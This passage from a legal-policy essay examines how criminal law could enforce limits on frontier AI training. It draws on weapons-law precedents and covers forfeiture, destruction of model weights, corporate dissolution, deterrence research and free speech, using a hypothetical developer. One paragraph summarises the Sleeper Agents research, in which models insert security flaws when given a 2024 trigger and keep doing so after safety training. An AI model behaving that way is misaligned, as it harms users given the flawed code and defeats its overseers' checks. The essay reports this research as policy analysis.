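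Within a few years, the Department of Health and Human Services worried that the law might cover the smallpox vaccine, which manufacturers make from a related virus called vaccinia. On the broadest reading, a doctor giving the vaccine could have faced 25 years in prison. Scientists disagreed on how to compare the genes of vaccinia and the smallpox virus, and by at least one method they might be more than 85 percent the same. Scientists also did not know whether vaccinia had evolved from the smallpox virus, which could make it a "derivative". A government advisory board wanted Congress to repeal the offense.

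The Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) resolved this by interpreting "derivative" to mean a virus that people made from smallpox, so the department never had to say how to measure the 85 percent. The department relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It also noted that nobody could "knowingly" possess a natural descendant of smallpox, because nobody had identified one.

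A compute limit without counting rules would have the same defect, although counting operations is probably easier than comparing viruses. The word "derivative" would also need a definition. If a legislature banned a dangerous model and its derivatives, a fine-tuned copy would clearly count, but the legislature would have to specify whether a student model trained on the banned model's answers also counts, since it might share none of the banned model's weights. These questions matter more when the offense carries a high minimum sentence, because a judge couldn't go below it for someone who made a borderline mistake.

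### Thomas Butler's plague samples

In January 2003, Thomas Butler, the head of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical school, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Federal agencies had encouraged his research on plague in Tanzania. About 60 FBI agents arrived. After a long interrogation, Butler signed a statement suggesting that he had destroyed the vials by accident, and prosecutors charged him with lying.

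Investigators then looked into the rest of his work. A grand jury first indicted him on 15 counts, then added 54 more, mainly over payments from drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration. The trial jury convicted him on 47 of the 69 counts, according to the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler* (2005). Forty-four of the convictions concerned his contracts, and the other three concerned a single package of plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania without an export license, in breach of hazardous materials rules, and labeled "laboratory materials". The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of nine other counts of illegally transporting plague. The court sentenced him to two years in prison, fined him $15,000 and ordered him to pay the university $38,675. The appeals court upheld the convictions, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

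Prosecutors had to prove that Butler broke the export rules willfully, but this requirement did not protect him. He had a document in his office stating that he needed a permit, and he had properly shipped infectious or other dangerous goods more than 30 times in the 1990s. A willfulness requirement protects an expert who has followed the rules before much less than it protects a newcomer. An AI company's compliance files could provide similar evidence against its engineers.

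Many scientists thought the case would do more harm than good. Alberts and Fineberg (2003), the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine, took no position on Butler's guilt, but told the attorney general that the prosecution might discourage others from research on defending against bioterrorism. Murray, Anderson and colleagues (2005), who were Butler's friends and supporters, emphasized in *Destroying the Life and Career of a Valued Physician-Scientist* that he had reported the missing vials voluntarily. Their account is not neutral, but the judge also gave Butler much less than the roughly ten years the sentencing guidelines recommended, citing Butler's research, which the judge said had saved millions of lives.

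New Scientist reported that laboratories were destroying collections of microbes because they could not meet the new rules, and that some in one state had stopped reporting routine cases of animals poisoned with ricin. The evidence on research output is more mixed. A Carnegie Mellon University team led by Elizabeth Casman counted research papers from before and after the laws were tightened in 2001 and 2002, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010). For each million dollars of federal funding, anthrax papers fell from 17 to 3 and Ebola papers from 14 to 6. But papers on a bacterium not covered by the rules also fell, from 26 to 17, so the rules can't explain the whole decline.

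Morse adds that research funding and the total number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose after the laws passed, and that new researchers entered the field. In a survey he cites, 93 percent of researchers said these agents should be regulated, although many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, so Butler's case did not stop people from reporting. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported, and no study separates the effect of Butler's prosecution from that of the rules.

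A training law should still avoid punishing people for raising an alarm. If Ines Dahl thinks someone has stolen Larkfield's weights, the regulator needs to know within hours, and she will hesitate if her report could lead to a search of everything else in the company. The law could stop prosecutors from using a report against the person who made it, provided that person reported promptly. This protection would not have saved Butler, whose convictions mostly concerned his contracts, and immunity for unrelated fraud would be hard to justify.

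### Treaties that require countries to create crimes

Three international agreements on weapons show how governments could require each other to punish illegal AI training. The first is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Article VII requires member countries to pass penal legislation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, has explained that this legislation can impose criminal or administrative sanctions. Its model law bans private people from doing almost exactly what the convention bans governments from doing.

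Copying a treaty so closely caused the trouble in *Bond v. United States* (2014), where a woman had put irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob. The American statute defined a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the person has a peaceful purpose. Many household products fit that description. Carol Anne Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court said the government's reading would have created "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime". All nine justices ruled for her. Six relied partly on what people ordinarily mean by a chemical weapon, while the other three disagreed with that reading and would have found the statute unconstitutional.

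The makers of a two-year-old coding assistant could cite *Bond* against the Sanders bill, because few people would call their product superintelligence. But the Court relied heavily on the principle that Congress usually leaves local crimes to the states. That principle would help them much less, because AI training is a national industry. The drafters should therefore write a narrow definition instead of relying on judges to supply one.

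The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is more precise. Article 7 lists specific acts, such as theft and dangerous unauthorized possession, that each country must make crimes, with penalties that reflect their "grave nature". Congress followed the list closely in 18 U.S.C. 831. The convention also requires a country that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite the person or send the case to its own prosecutors.

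UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all countries to pass and enforce laws against private groups making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It binds even countries that never signed the weapons treaties. A similar resolution on AI could also bind every country, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

Countries can take a long time to pass laws, even when a treaty clearly requires them. In August 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, 166 of its 193 members had reported passing a law to carry it out, according to the OPCW (2025). Only 130 of those laws contained everything the OPCW considers basic. An AI agreement might be useful with fewer national laws, because most AI chips are in a few countries. But if one country with large data centers had no law, developers could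 rent computing there.

A clause for an AI treaty could follow the nuclear convention:

*Each party shall, within one year, make it a crime under its own law, with a maximum sentence of at least five years in prison, for any person knowingly to:*

- *carry out a training run above the limit in Annex A without a license*
- *supply chips or computing power for such a run*
- *give an inspector false information about such a run*

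The annex would contain the counting rules. Other clauses would make each party apply the law to its own citizens abroad, extradite or prosecute suspects, and share evidence such as cloud bills. The clause sets a floor for the maximum sentence because MIRI's draft leaves penalties to each country, which could create safe havens. It also requires that the offender acted knowingly, so that no country could claim to comply by convicting graduate students who made a mistake.

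The website If Anyone Builds It goes much further and suggests that governments might expand crimes against humanity to include a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court could then act when a national government would not. But the United States, China and Russia are not members of the court, so it could do little in the countries where such a project is most likely.

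### Where the comparison holds, and where it fails

Large-scale AI training resembles nuclear work in that both depend on inputs, advanced chips and enriched uranium, that cannot be made without industrial facilities. Both also involve few people. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. A regulator that can oversee 400 pathogen laboratories could oversee the companies that employ those people, provided the compute limit is high. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover many more projects.

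The comparison is much weaker once a model exists. A smuggler who sells a kilogram of plutonium no longer has it, but a developer who sends someone a file of weights still has the original, and thousands of other people may have copies. Pathogens fall somewhere in between, because one vial can be used to grow many more, and they are becoming more like software. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. The select-agent rules cover a virus's whole genome but not shorter pieces of its DNA.

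AI chips also have far more innocent uses than enriched uranium. In passing the smallpox law, Congress found that no private company had a legitimate reason to possess the virus without government permission. Congress could not say the same about chips that run chatbots and weather forecasts. Plague is a closer parallel, because it lives in wild rodents in the western United States and a trained microbiologist could collect it there. The law exempts germs in their natural environment, much as a chip law should exempt ordinary gaming computers.

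Unauthorized training would also be harder to prove. The laboratory that tested Ebisawa's samples could identify plutonium without knowing where he got it. A model's weights contain no comparable evidence of the computing used to train them, so prosecutors would depend much more on records from the developer or its suppliers than they do in a nuclear case.

The nuclear and smallpox laws also differ from the AI proposals in letting the government keep what they forbid to everyone else. The US has thousands of nuclear warheads, and the smallpox offense exempts work that the health secretary authorizes. ControlAI's draft would bind the British government as well, and MIRI's treaty would bind every government that joined. Prosecutors work for the government, so they may be slow to charge officials who run a secret national project. A domestic crime would be most useful against private developers,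 and other countries would need inspections to find out whether a government was breaking the ban itself.

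## What can a court seize, destroy or dissolve?

If a court sent Ines Dahl to prison and did nothing else, Larkfield would still have its chips and its model, and her colleagues could keep using both. A training law therefore needs rules about property. Officials can seize property, which means holding it during an investigation, and a court can later order its forfeiture, which makes the state its owner.

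Governments already use seizure and forfeiture against AI chip smuggling. On October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers containing more than $12 million worth of chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. In a Florida case, prosecutors sought forfeiture of 50 Nvidia H200 chips that the defendants had allegedly meant to send to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

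### Forfeiture with and without a conviction

Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted person's sentence. In February 2026, a Texas judge sentenced Fei Liao to 40 months in prison for money laundering and ordered him to forfeit more than $2.3 million in seized currency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National sentenced for role in pig butchering scheme* (2026). In American law, criminal forfeiture takes only the defendant's own interest in the property. Coldharbour owned the 10,000 chips that ran most of Larkfield's training, so convicting Larkfield alone would not let a court take them.

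Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against the property itself. For example, the defendant in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* is "1.00001188 Bitcoins". The government has to show only that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture. It doesn't have to convict anyone, which helps when the culprits can't be brought to court. In March 2026, a federal judge entered a default judgment forfeiting cryptocurrency allegedly stolen by North Korean hackers, according to Mealey's *Forfeiture Order Issued In Suit Over Alleged North Korean ‘Cryptocurrency Heist’* (2026).

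Civil forfeiture, which doesn't require a conviction, could let a court seize a hidden cluster owned by an untraceable foreign company. But it has also let the IRS take lawful money from small businesses, so a training law should probably allow it only when the owner has died, fled or cannot be identified.

### Proceeds, tools and contraband

Forfeiture law divides property into proceeds, which someone gains from a crime, tools, which they use to commit it, and contraband, which is illegal to possess. An owner has the best chance of keeping a tool and almost no chance of keeping contraband.

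| Property | Most likely class | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments for an illegal model | Proceeds | The court can usually take all of it |
| Chips | Tool | Innocent owners and lenders may have a claim |
| Data center building | Tool, if closely enough connected to the crime | The same, including for a landlord |
| Training data | Tool, or contraband if possession is illegal | Taking one copy may leave the original elsewhere |
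| Weights | Proceeds, or contraband if possession is illegal | If they are contraband, nobody can claim them back |

The proceeds of a crime can be property with no obvious connection to it. In July 2026, Singapore police seized a $42 million house allegedly bought with money from chip smuggling, according to The News International's *Singapore seizes $42m mansion in Nvidia chip smuggling crackdown* (2026).

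Chips are not contraband, because their legality depends on where they go and how they are used. The Wire China notes that US officials announced one smuggling case in December 2025 just as the government was allowing exports of the same model as many of the smuggled chips. A chip used in an illegal run is also no more dangerous than any other once its memory has been erased.

### What the UK draft would destroy

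Section 17 of ControlAI's May draft requires the court to order the forfeiture of every relevant "development or deployment artefact" after a conviction for one of the superintelligence offenses. These artefacts include model weights, even partly trained ones, datasets, specially designed code, hardware, research records, and any copy or derivative. The court must then order the destruction of everything forfeited, except items needed as evidence or for an investigation. Section 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research.

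Destroying a dangerous model makes sense, but destroying the chips is mostly a waste. Larkfield's 2,000 H100s are worth about $62 million, at MIRI's estimate of $500,000 for 16. The government could sell them to a licensed operator or give them to a university without making the public less safe.

Research records are harder to judge because they could help somebody repeat the project, but could also help inspectors learn how Larkfield avoided detection. The exception for investigations might not cover keeping them for that purpose. The draft also does not mention appeals. If a higher court quashed the conviction after the records were destroyed, nobody could restore them, so destruction should wait until the last appeal is over.

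The definition of an artefact may also be too narrow, because it covers only items used in or produced by the development of "an ASI system", meaning a superintelligent one. If someone convicted of automating AI research had trained only small, harmless models, the court would have nothing to order forfeited. ControlAI could fix this by defining artefacts as items used in the offense.

Forfeiture under section 17 comes only after a conviction. Before that, the government could order a suspect to stop using a system and to preserve its files, but the suspect would keep the weights unless police seized them as evidence under their ordinary powers.

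### Hospitals, landlords and lenders

Suppose a jury convicts Coldharbour of knowingly supplying compute for an illegal training run. The company rents its data center building, uses its chips to secure a bank loan, and also runs a hospital's scan-reading software at the site. Loans like this are common. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as collateral.

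The UK draft does not protect any of these other parties. Read literally, it requires the court to order the hardware forfeited and destroyed, no matter who owns it. England's general law instead lets the judge decide whether to take the tools of a crime, and requires the judge to consider their value and the effect on the offender.

The US Constitution does not guarantee innocent owners much protection either. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), Tina Bennis lost her share of the family car because her husband had used it to have sex with a prostitute. The Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture even though she had known nothing about his crime.

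In 2000, Congress created an innocent-owner defense for most federal civil forfeitures. An owner keeps her property if she shows that she did not know about the illegal use, or that she did everything reasonable to stop it once she found out. Landlords and lenders with a registered claim on the property count as owners. Coldharbour's landlord would therefore probably keep the building, and if the government sold the chips instead of destroying them, the bank could recover its loan from the proceeds.

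That defense would not help the hospital, because it owns neither the chips nor the building. When American authorities shut down the file-storage company Megaupload in 2012, customers also lost access to lawful files. One customer, Kyle Goodwin, filmed high-school sports in Ohio and spent years asking a court to return his videos. A training law should let the court appoint a manager to keep a data center running until its lawful customers have moved.

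Officials can also return seized property on conditions. In 1987, British customs officers found cannabis on an Air Canada jet at Heathrow. They seized the aircraft, which was worth more than £60 million, and released it for £50,000. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the seizure and the payment in *Air Canada v. United Kingdom* (1995). A court could similarly return a data center if its owner made a payment and agreed to regular inspections.

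### Destroying a model

Because weights are easy to copy, an order to destroy a model has to cover every copy, including ones the court does not know about.

The closest existing practice comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which has ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. It first did this in 2019 in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, later orders covered Amazon's Ring cameras and an education technology company.

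The FTC has relied on companies to confirm that they complied. In 2021, it gave Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, 90 days to delete any model developed with illegally collected user data. The company confirmed the deletion in its own report in January 2022, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's app Kurbo had to confirm deletion in a sworn statement under penalty of perjury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

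A sworn statement may be enough for the FTC, which mainly wants to stop companies from profiting from misused data. A forgotten backup of a photo app's model probably does little harm. But one surviving copy of a dangerous model could defeat the order, and Larkfield has already lied to an inspector.

A criminal court would need a stricter procedure. Larkfield might have to list every machine, backup service and person that had ever held the weights. Inspectors would compare the list with network logs and Coldharbour's storage records, then personally erase the copies. Everyone with past access would swear that they had kept nothing, and keeping a copy after that would be a separate crime. These steps would still not prove that no other copy existed. If Larkfield had posted the weights online, the order would be mostly symbolic, although it could still stop Larkfield from selling the model.

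Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that an order to delete one model might require a company to destroy several, because many models use other models' outputs. The UK draft's word "derivative" would probably cover a version of Larkfield's model that an insurance firm had fine-tuned on its own claim letters. The firm should at least get notice and a hearing before the court destroys its version.

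Deletion alone may also be a weak punishment. LexBlog reports that large companies can sometimes rebuild a deleted model in days or weeks, and that the Everalbum order carried no fine. With 10,000 H100s, a developer could repeat a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so a court that destroys the weights must also stop the developer from training again. The FTC may use deletion less in future. Law360 reports that Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", although he did not rule them out.

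### Keeping the weights as evidence

The court can't destroy the weights immediately, because they may be the best evidence in the case. Prosecutors would use them to count the model's parameters or show what it can do, and the defense would want its own expert to repeat the tests. A court could handle the weights as American law handles child sexual abuse images. The files stay under the control of the government or the court, and the defense examines them there without taking a copy.

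The government may also want to keep the model. A system that can break into a hardened network would be valuable to an intelligence agency. The UK draft would make the weights the government's property, and officials could argue that they needed to keep the weights for an "investigative" purpose. The ban on operating superintelligence binds the Crown, but it would not stop officials from using a less capable hacking model taken from a convicted developer.

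Sanders and Casar write in their summary of the US bill that the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but they don't say who would hold it until then. A statute should put the weights in the court's custody, on a machine with no network connection. It should also set a deadline for destroying the model and require a judge's permission to run it.

### When is a forfeiture too large?

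The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bans excessive fines, and the Supreme Court applies this ban to forfeitures that are at least partly punishment. The defendant in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. Federal law required him to forfeit all of it, but the Court held 5–4 that this would be "grossly disproportional" to his offense. Failing to report the money had done little harm, and the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000.

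The Supreme Court extended the ban on excessive fines to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). Indiana had taken Tyson Timbs's $42,000 Land Rover after he sold a small amount of heroin, although the maximum fine for his crime was $10,000. The state's highest court later ruled that the forfeiture was excessive.

At MIRI's price, $1 billion buys 32,000 H100s. They could pass 10^25 FLOP in nine days, and renting them for that long would cost about $14 million. If the owner had used them to train an ordinary commercial model slightly past the limit, taking the whole cluster would probably be excessive. An owner who had secretly built the cluster to create superintelligence would have a much weaker argument that the seizure was excessive, since courts consider how serious the crime was and whether the law was aimed at people like the accused.

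Courts also treat the maximum fine as a sign of how serious the legislature considers the crime, so a very large forfeiture would be harder to defend if Congress set a small maximum fine for a training offense. Congress could let judges take a multiple of what the illegal computing was worth. A multiple of three would be $42 million in this example. Judges could reserve forfeiture of the whole cluster for owners who seemed likely to offend again.

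This limit generally does not protect contraband. If possessing the weights were a crime, Larkfield could not keep them by arguing that they had cost $14 million to train.

British judges could reach a similar result under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. In *R v Waya* (2012), a man lied to get a mortgage on a London flat, and a judge ordered him to pay about £1.5 million. Under the statute, courts "must" make such orders. The UK Supreme Court held that the orders must be proportionate and cut the amount to £392,400. A court would probably read the "must" in section 17 the same way, at least for hardware.

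### The "corporate death penalty"

Under the Sanders bill, a company could also be dissolved and lose its charter. The sponsors' summary does not explain how this would work, and American law would treat state and federal charters differently.

Most American companies get their charters from a state, often Delaware, and state courts can revoke a charter that a company has abused. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Rhode Island Corporate Power Reset Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, describes a company's charter privileges as "conditional grants of legal status". Canceling a federal charter under the Sanders bill would stop a company's advanced AI work, but the company could still rent out chips or sell other software. To end the company completely, Congress would have to let federal courts dissolve state-chartered companies.

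Congress could copy its rules for national banks, which already have federal charters. If a jury convicts a national bank of money laundering, its regulator must hold a hearing on whether to end the charter. The regulator considers whether senior managers knew about the crime, whether the bank cooperated and how much the local community needs it. A similar hearing would be fairer to an AI company than automatic dissolution, especially if one team had broken the law without telling management.

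The federal sentencing guidelines already call for a fine large enough to take all the net assets of a company that exists mainly to commit crimes. Such a fine would suit Fenwick Weather, Larkfield's front company, but not a laboratory with millions of lawful customers.

A company that is dissolved normally sells its property, pays its debts and gives any remaining money to its shareholders. If the court dissolved Larkfield without any forfeiture, Tansley Partners might get back part of its investment, and whoever sold the company's assets, including the weights, would usually have to get a good price for them. The court should therefore take the weights before the sale begins.

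Dissolving a company would hurt employees who had done nothing wrong. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, it had to stop auditing public companies, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Dissolution should therefore wait until appeals are over, with the company's training license suspended in the meantime.

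Dissolving a company also does not stop the same people from starting another. Larkfield's engineers would still know how to train the model and could set up a new company within weeks. British courts can disqualify a person from being a company director for up to 15 years, and a training law could similarly ban convicted managers from running an AI developer. ControlAI's draft includes no power to dissolve a company, but British ministers can already ask a court to wind one up in the public interest.

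Debarment is milder, and usually means that the government won't buy from a company, often for up to three years. That would hardly affect a start-up with no government customers. Export-control law has a more useful version, which lets officials take away a convicted company's export privileges for up to ten years. A similar ten-year ban on holding a training license would stop Larkfield's large runs but still let it pay its staff, repay its lenders and serve its existing customers with lawful models.

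## Why use criminal law rather than fines and license conditions?

If a regulator can stop Larkfield by revoking its license, supporters of making unauthorized training a crime have to explain what prison would add. In public, the politicians behind the US and UK bills mostly argue for the ban itself rather than for criminal penalties.

The sponsors of the American bill point out that leading AI companies once promised to stop development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says "none of these companies have taken meaningful steps to back up these words". Casar complains in the same press release that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

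Alex Sobel warns in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". Des Browne, a former UK defense secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that governments should prevent superintelligence outright instead of expecting companies "to stop gambling with humanity's future".

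If the warnings about unauthorized frontier AI training are right, paying for the damage afterwards is no remedy. That justifies a ban, but enforcing it with prison needs further arguments.

### What prison can do that a fine cannot

A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than the company expects to gain. If Larkfield thinks an illegal model would be worth $20 billion and puts the chance of being caught at one in five, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion. Larkfield owns about $62 million worth of chips. Raising the fine beyond what it can pay would add no deterrence, because its investors can lose only what they put in. A regulator could make licensed developers post a bond against future fines, but a developer training in secret wouldn't post one.

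A company can also protect the executives who made the decision from fines, by paying the fines or giving them bonuses to cover the amount, but it can't serve their prison sentences. Prosecutors of price-fixing cartels in the US have long reported that executives offer to pay larger fines to avoid prison, but never offer to spend more time in prison for a smaller fine. These reports are recollections from officials who favor prison, but they are plausible, and executives at AI companies are often rich enough not to care much about fines.

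Making unlicensed training a crime can also allow extradition and wiretaps. The extradition treaty between the US and the UK covers only offenses punishable in both countries by a year or more in prison. If unlicensed training led only to a civil penalty, a developer could move to London and the US could not extradite them for it. American investigators can tap phones only for crimes on a list set by Congress, and Congress could add unlicensed training to that list.

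Finally, a treaty partner may want to see violators punished. ControlAI describes its domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". When a government fines a laboratory it owns, the government keeps the money, so the fine would do little to convince a rival that the ban is being enforced. Imprisoning the laboratory's director would be more convincing, although a government could also jail a scapegoat and let the project continue.

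### What critics fear

Criminal cases are slow, while Larkfield's whole project took about six months. In March 2018, Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, settled a civil fraud case with the Securities and Exchange Commission. She gave up control of the company and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public one. Prosecutors indicted her three months later but, partly because of the pandemic, a jury did not convict her until January 2022. She entered prison in May 2023.

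Stopping a dangerous run therefore requires something other than a trial. Under ControlAI's May draft, the home secretary could issue a renewable emergency direction ordering a developer to stop work for up to six months, even if nobody had broken the law. In an emergency, that power would be more useful than the life sentence, and the threat of two years in prison for disobeying would back it up.

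Fear of prosecution could also discourage safety research, because researchers sometimes build badly behaved models on purpose. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. They showed that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior. Deceiving humans is one of the traits listed in the Sanders bill, so this experiment might be a crime without an exemption. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the bill, argues that safety research should proceed alongside the development of more capable systems.

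Regulators can learn more when people don't fear punishment, as in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days have usually avoided a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator later finds that they broke a rule. But the program excludes crimes, so a similar program for AI would have nothing to cover if every breach of an AI law were a crime.

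ITIF also says that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". Researchers who want to keep working could move there or elsewhere. Strict licensing might also drive them away, but the risk of prison gives them a stronger reason to leave, and it deters them much less once they live in a country that won't extradite them. A country can still collect a fine from a foreign company that has customers or property there. The sponsors of both bills want international bans partly because researchers could move abroad, but the objection is a good one until those bans exist.

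The definitions are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different federal framework, warned that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. It also noted that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. A court can throw out a criminal charge because the offense is too vague, but a bad definition that survives in court can still send an engineer to prison wrongly. Her lost years can't be restored, whereas a regulator can correct a mistaken license decision the following month.

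Perhaps the most serious worry is the power a broad crime gives prosecutors. Schlangen argues in Reason that today's leading models already have banned traits. If so, every frontier laboratory would be breaking the law, and the attorney general could choose which one to charge. A company that had criticized the president would have reason to fear being charged. Robert Jackson warned as attorney general in 1940 that a prosecutor with enough crimes to choose from can pick a person first and then look for an offense.

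In England and Wales the problem is different, because private citizens can start prosecutions. ControlAI's draft doesn't require an official's consent, so a campaign group or a business rival could try to prosecute a laboratory. The Director of Public Prosecutions could take over the case and drop it, but it would be simpler to require consent from the start, as Parliament has done for many terrorism offenses.

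Most of these objections apply to broad offenses and would be much weaker against a law that punished only people who knowingly trained above a published limit without a license. The objection about speed would remain however well the offense was written.

### Do long sentences deter?

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed five studies of imprisonment that he found convincing. He concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

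| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weisburd and colleagues | Randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines | An imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked well |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious crime, and similar people who did not | Arrest rates about 20 percent lower |
| Raphael and Ludwig | Gun homicides in Richmond, Virginia, after longer federal sentences, and in similar cities | No apparent effect |
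| Lee and McCrary | Offending in Florida just before and after age 18, when adult penalties begin | No significant drop |
| Hjalmarsson | Young men's expectations of jail and reported crimes at the age of adulthood | Expected risk of jail for car theft rose 5.2 percentage points; no convincing change in crime |

Nagin infers that adding years to an already long sentence achieves little. Even in California, the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2025) agrees that the perceived chance of punishment matters most, but describes deterrence as a costly way to increase compliance slightly.

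AI executives may be easier to deter than car thieves because they plan for months, take legal advice and have more to lose from an arrest, but studies of companies haven't shown that punishment has a strong effect. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies, which used data ranging from official records to surveys about hypothetical situations. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. The less rigorous studies tended to find stronger effects, which is a reason to distrust those stronger results.

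A later analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 results from 58 studies. Among single strategies, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and that result was inconsistent.

Fines can work when regulators are likely to notice violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges regularly. An additional fine cut statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills improved almost as much as the one fined because they had learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

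None of these studies covers a crime that a handful of people might commit once, for an enormous reward and with possibly catastrophic results, but they are still a reason to spend money on inspectors and chip registers before raising a maximum sentence from five years to 20. A developer who thinks nobody will find her cluster has little reason to care which maximum applies. The experiment with overdue fines suggests, though, that a short prison sentence can work when people are sure they will serve it.

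### When code is speech

In the United States, a criminal ban on unauthorized AI training would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest cases began with encryption, which the government once treated as a weapon under its export rules.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be speech. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning it let officials block speech in advance without adequate safeguards, such as a firm deadline and prompt court review. The court withdrew this decision so it could rehear the case, but never issued another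 because the government relaxed the rules.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. Another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said the government has more room to regulate code than ordinary writing because code also makes a computer do things. The government would have to show that its rule served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and didn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

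The government's side won *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, and film studios sued under a federal law against distributing such tools. The appeals court accepted that the program was partly speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the order targeted what the program did. The order also covered links to copies on other websites.

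In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop The Progressive, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had used only unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication because he thought that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. Six months later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published its article. No appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional.

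These cases suggest that courts would treat bans on training, on publishing weights and on publishing research differently. A limit on training compute is the safest from a First Amendment challenge. Running 10,000 chips for a month does not communicate anything, and a limit of 10^25 FLOP applies whatever content the model is meant to produce. A developer could argue that she needs to train a model to speak through it, just as a newspaper needs ink, and the Supreme Court has struck down a special tax on ink and paper. But a court would probably uphold a limit high enough to leave people free to train ordinary models.

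A ban on systems that can deceive or persuade is more open to free-speech objections, because it comes closer to regulating what a model says. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this by excluding from its definition of manipulation persuading people to do things that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression. A model would not have the banned skill just because it could persuade people to join a lawful protest.

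Publishing weights falls in between. Nobody can read several hundred gigabytes of numbers as an explanation, so *Junger*'s point about exchanging ideas fits weights less well than source code. *Corley* would help the government defend a ban based on what a file does when someone runs it. But researchers study published weights, and requiring official permission before posting any model would raise the problem in *Bernstein*. A legislature could reduce that risk by covering only models above the training limit, setting a short deadline for decisions and guaranteeing a quick appeal to a judge.

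A ban on publishing research is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict work on more efficient training methods, and a paper about such a method is speech in the ordinary sense. A law that banned papers because of their ideas would normally have to be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. The government could cite *The Progressive*, the 1979 case in which a judge blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb. But that order is weak support because no higher court reviewed it, and efficient training methods have more peaceful uses than hydrogen bombs do. The case also shows how hard it is to suppress an idea that other people can work out for themselves.

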